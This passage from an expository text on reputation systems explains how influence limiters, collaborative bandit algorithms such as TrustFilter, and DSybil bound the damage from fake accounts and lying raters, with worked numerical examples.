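The limiter restricts each witness's influence on the next item so that it can't do more harm than its net credit so far plus a small allowance, $c/n$. A witness can therefore never do more than $c/n$ of net damage, and an attacker with $n$ accounts can't do more than $c$ in total. This guarantee holds no matter how many witnesses lie. Resnick and Sami also show that a witness who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

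But the limiter also ignores much of what honest newcomers report. The information it discards from each honest witness is at most of order $\log(n/c)$. The bound is logarithmic because a witness with more influence can earn more on the next item, so influence compounds. For example, suppose $c=1$ and each helpful rating doubles a witness's influence. Going from $1/n$ to full influence takes about ten helpful ratings if the system must withstand 1,000 fake accounts, and about 20 if it must withstand a million.

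In 2008, Resnick and Sami proved that any scheme with the same protection must discard information of order $\log(n/c)$ from each honest witness in the worst case. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some will be right several times by luck, and nobody can reliably tell them from well-informed witnesses until they have rated many items. A scheme that limits the influence of lucky guessers must therefore limit that of informed witnesses too. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, the scheme must discard everything honest witnesses report, so this approach also fails when identities are free.

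The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker might give a rating that does little immediate harm but misleads the system about later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious threat for recommender systems than for markets, because attackers can often predict how a well-known algorithm will respond.

### Seeing only the outcome of one's own choice

The halving rule depends on learning whether a seller was good, but in practice an asker who avoids a seller usually never finds out. If 999 liars call every seller bad, an asker who follows the majority never buys anything and never catches them. To catch them, the asker has to try some sellers against the majority's advice.

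In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, someone chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the result of the option chosen. A buyer choosing among $m$ sellers faces this problem, and working alone needs on the order of $m\log m$ purchases to do nearly as well as by always buying from the best seller. *Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2005) shows that honest buyers can learn much faster by sharing advice, even when some of the other buyers are Byzantine.

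Kleinberg explains the idea with sellers that are either always good or always bad. Each buyer makes a short random list of sellers and other buyers. In every round, it picks an entry at random and either tries that seller or follows that buyer's advice. Once it finds a good seller, it stays with that seller. Liars can waste a buyer's time, but they can't make it settle on a bad seller, because it judges sellers by its own experience. Honest buyers who have found a good seller pass it on to others, so the number who have found one grows exponentially. With $n$ buyers, all the honest buyers find a good seller in time of order $\log n$.

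The full algorithm, *TrustFilter*, allows quality to change. Each buyer keeps a probability for trying each seller and for asking every other buyer, and raises the probability of choices that turn out well. When one buyer asks another, the second buyer's probabilities determine the next step, and so on until the chain reaches a seller. The honest share $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily small, and nobody needs to know it. But the guaranteed learning time grows as $1/\alpha^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting the honest share from 10% to 1% makes it about 1,000 times as long.

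TrustFilter assumes that honest buyers fall into groups whose members would get the same average quality from the same seller at the same time. Christiano (2017) objects in *Manipulation-resistant online learning* that a dishonest seller is likely to break this assumption, for example by treating buyers differently. He proves that bounds as strong as Awerbuch and Kleinberg's are impossible without some statistical assumption.

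Christiano compares the honest users with a group who knew one another from the start and pooled their data. If a share $\varepsilon$ of users are manipulative and each user makes $t$ decisions, the extra loss per user in his simplest setting is of order $\sqrt{t\varepsilon}$. With 10% manipulators, ignoring constants, that is about 3.2 extra mistakes over 100 decisions but 0.32 on a single decision, so someone who buys only once gets little protection.

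He gets a better bound when the system knows who is connected to whom, because honest people may have few dishonest friends. The share of honest users' links that lead to manipulators then replaces $\varepsilon$. If that share is 0.1%, the extra loss on a single decision falls to about 0.03. The guarantee holds for every group of users at once, so it also covers a small group with unusual tastes. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a similar guarantee for users who decide whether to deal with one another, with a loss per user that doesn't depend on the number of users.

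In some settings the number of liars matters more than their share. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022) reports that when $n$ honest agents and $m$ malicious ones can all communicate, existing algorithms have a loss proportional to $m+K/n$, where $K$ is the number of options. An agent working alone has a loss proportional to $K$. With 1,000 options, 50 honest agents and ten malicious ones, collaboration reduces the loss from 1,000 to 30, ignoring constants. With 1,000 malicious agents, collaboration no longer helps. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (2022) also finds a clear benefit from collaboration when the share of adversaries is small, and proves that its bound on the loss is nearly the best possible.

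### Ten billion fake voters

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) describes a method for systems in which an attacker can create enormous numbers of accounts. The asker repeatedly looks for one good item in a set, such as an interesting news story or an undamaged file. Other users vote for items they like, and the asker keeps a trust score for each voter that starts at zero.

1. If the voters for some item have a total trust above a fixed threshold, the item is *overwhelming*, and the system recommends it. If there are several, it can recommend any of them.
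2. If no item is overwhelming, the system recommends one at random.
3. If a recommended item is bad, the system halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
4. If it is good and was not overwhelming, voters with no trust share a fixed amount equally, and the system then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
5. If it is good but was already overwhelming, nobody gains trust.

Step 5 stops liars from gaining trust by voting for items the system would have recommended anyway. Without it, a million fake accounts could vote for every good item until each account had enough trust to make a bad item overwhelming on its own. They could then cause a million bad recommendations. Liars can exploit step 5 by making good items overwhelming so that honest voters gain no trust, but the asker then gets a good item.

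DSybil needs a few honest voters who share the asker's taste and between them have voted for a large share $s$ of the good items. Let $D$ be the smallest number of such voters, $q$ the share of items that are good, and $W$ and $M$ the largest numbers of honest and fake voters on any one item. The expected number of bad recommendations is then at most

$$\frac{1+2q}{qs}\,D\,\big\lceil\log_2 4(W+M)\big\rceil,$$

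where the brackets mean rounding up. With $q=0.5$, $s=0.6$, $D=5$ and about 1,000 honest voters per item, this is about 730 for a million fake voters per item and 1,200 for ten billion. Yu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the order of $D\log M$.

They checked whether $D$ is small using a year of votes by about 500,000 users of the news site Digg. Even if only one user in 100 shared the asker's taste, fewer than five voters covered 60% of the stories, because some people vote far more than others. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240 voters.

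With ten billion fake voters on each story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations would be bad, or 4% if the person receiving them had used the system for a month before the attack. To keep the number of fake voters from growing further, Yu and colleagues suggest making every account solve a one-minute computer puzzle each week once votes on an item pass a threshold such as a billion.

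Having each honest voter vote on more items helps far more than adding honest voters. If every honest voter votes on twice as many items, $D$ and the loss roughly halve. Doubling the number of honest voters without changing how they vote reduces only the logarithm, by about 1.

Because $M$ is finite, DSybil doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's result for unlimited accounts. DSybil also needs good items to be common enough to find at random, and an asker who can tolerate hundreds of bad ones. A boring news story wastes only a minute, but few buyers could afford hundreds of failed orders.

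### When the record is false

All of these methods need outcomes that liars can't fake. If a platform judges witnesses by outcomes that other buyers report, a seller's fake customers can confirm the praise of its fake witnesses, and the one-half limit applies again. TrustFilter and DSybil avoid this problem because each asker relies on its own outcomes.

Even those can be wrong. Someone who buys a fake painting may believe for years that it is genuine, and would meanwhile reward the witnesses who praised the seller.

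The number of decisions matters too. A limit of nine mistakes doesn't protect someone who will buy only three houses, since all three purchases could go wrong without exceeding the limit. It also doesn't protect someone who couldn't recover from a single mistake.

### Fifty small deals and one large one

The mistake bounds count all mistakes equally, but liars can choose when to lie. In the opening example, all nine mistakes could fall on the nine most expensive purchases.

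Suppose an asker uses weighted majority with $\eta=0.5$ and has 101 witnesses, of whom 100 are honest and one is a liar. The asker makes 50 deals worth \$10 each. Each honest witness is wrong about ten of the deals, and their errors are spread evenly, so 80 of them are right about any given deal. The liar knows the truth and is right about all 50 deals. The asker is also right about all 50.

Each honest witness now has a weight of $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001, and all 100 together have 0.098. The liar still has a weight of 1. (If the honest witnesses' errors were random instead, their total would average about 0.5, half the liar's weight.) The next deal is worth \$10,000. All the honest witnesses warn the asker, but the liar says "good" and outvotes them. The asker loses the money, although 99% of its witnesses were honest and a simple majority vote would have prevented the loss.

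The liar has now made one mistake, so the weighted-majority bound allows the asker up to 18. The asker has made only one, so the bound still holds, but that mistake cost 1,000 times as much as a mistake on a small deal.

Hedge can use money lost instead of the number of mistakes, because its proof works for any losses between 0 and 1. If a loss of \$10,000 counts as 1, a loss of \$10 counts as 0.001. Following the best witness would have cost \$100 over the 51 deals. The bound on the asker's expected loss is about \$92,000, and no choice of $\eta$ brings it below \$46,000. The bound is no help here, because the asker had only \$10,500 at stake.

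Weighting errors by the money at stake stops this attack. Ten \$10 errors reduce an honest witness's weight only to 0.993, so the asker follows the liar on the large deal about 1% of the time, for an expected loss of \$100. But the asker now learns almost nothing from the small deals. If 60 of 100 witnesses were liars who had reported honestly until the large deal, the asker would follow them about 60% of the time and lose \$6,000 on average. When a deal is much larger than all earlier ones, the asker again needs an honest majority.

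An asker could also adapt the influence limiter by measuring help and harm in dollars. The witnesses' net credits for a \$10 deal can total at most \$10, so after 50 deals they have earned at most \$500 between them. If the initial allowances are small, the liar could then move the predicted chance of success on the \$10,000 deal by at most about five percentage points. But all the honest witnesses together couldn't move it much further, so their warnings would hardly help.

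Splitting the large deal is safer where possible, as it would be for a bulk order of parts but not for a house. If the asker pays in 100 instalments of \$100 and checks each delivery before paying for the next, weighted majority halves the liar's weight after every failure. After four failures, the liar's weight is 0.0625, less than the honest witnesses' 0.098, so the asker stops buying after losing \$400.
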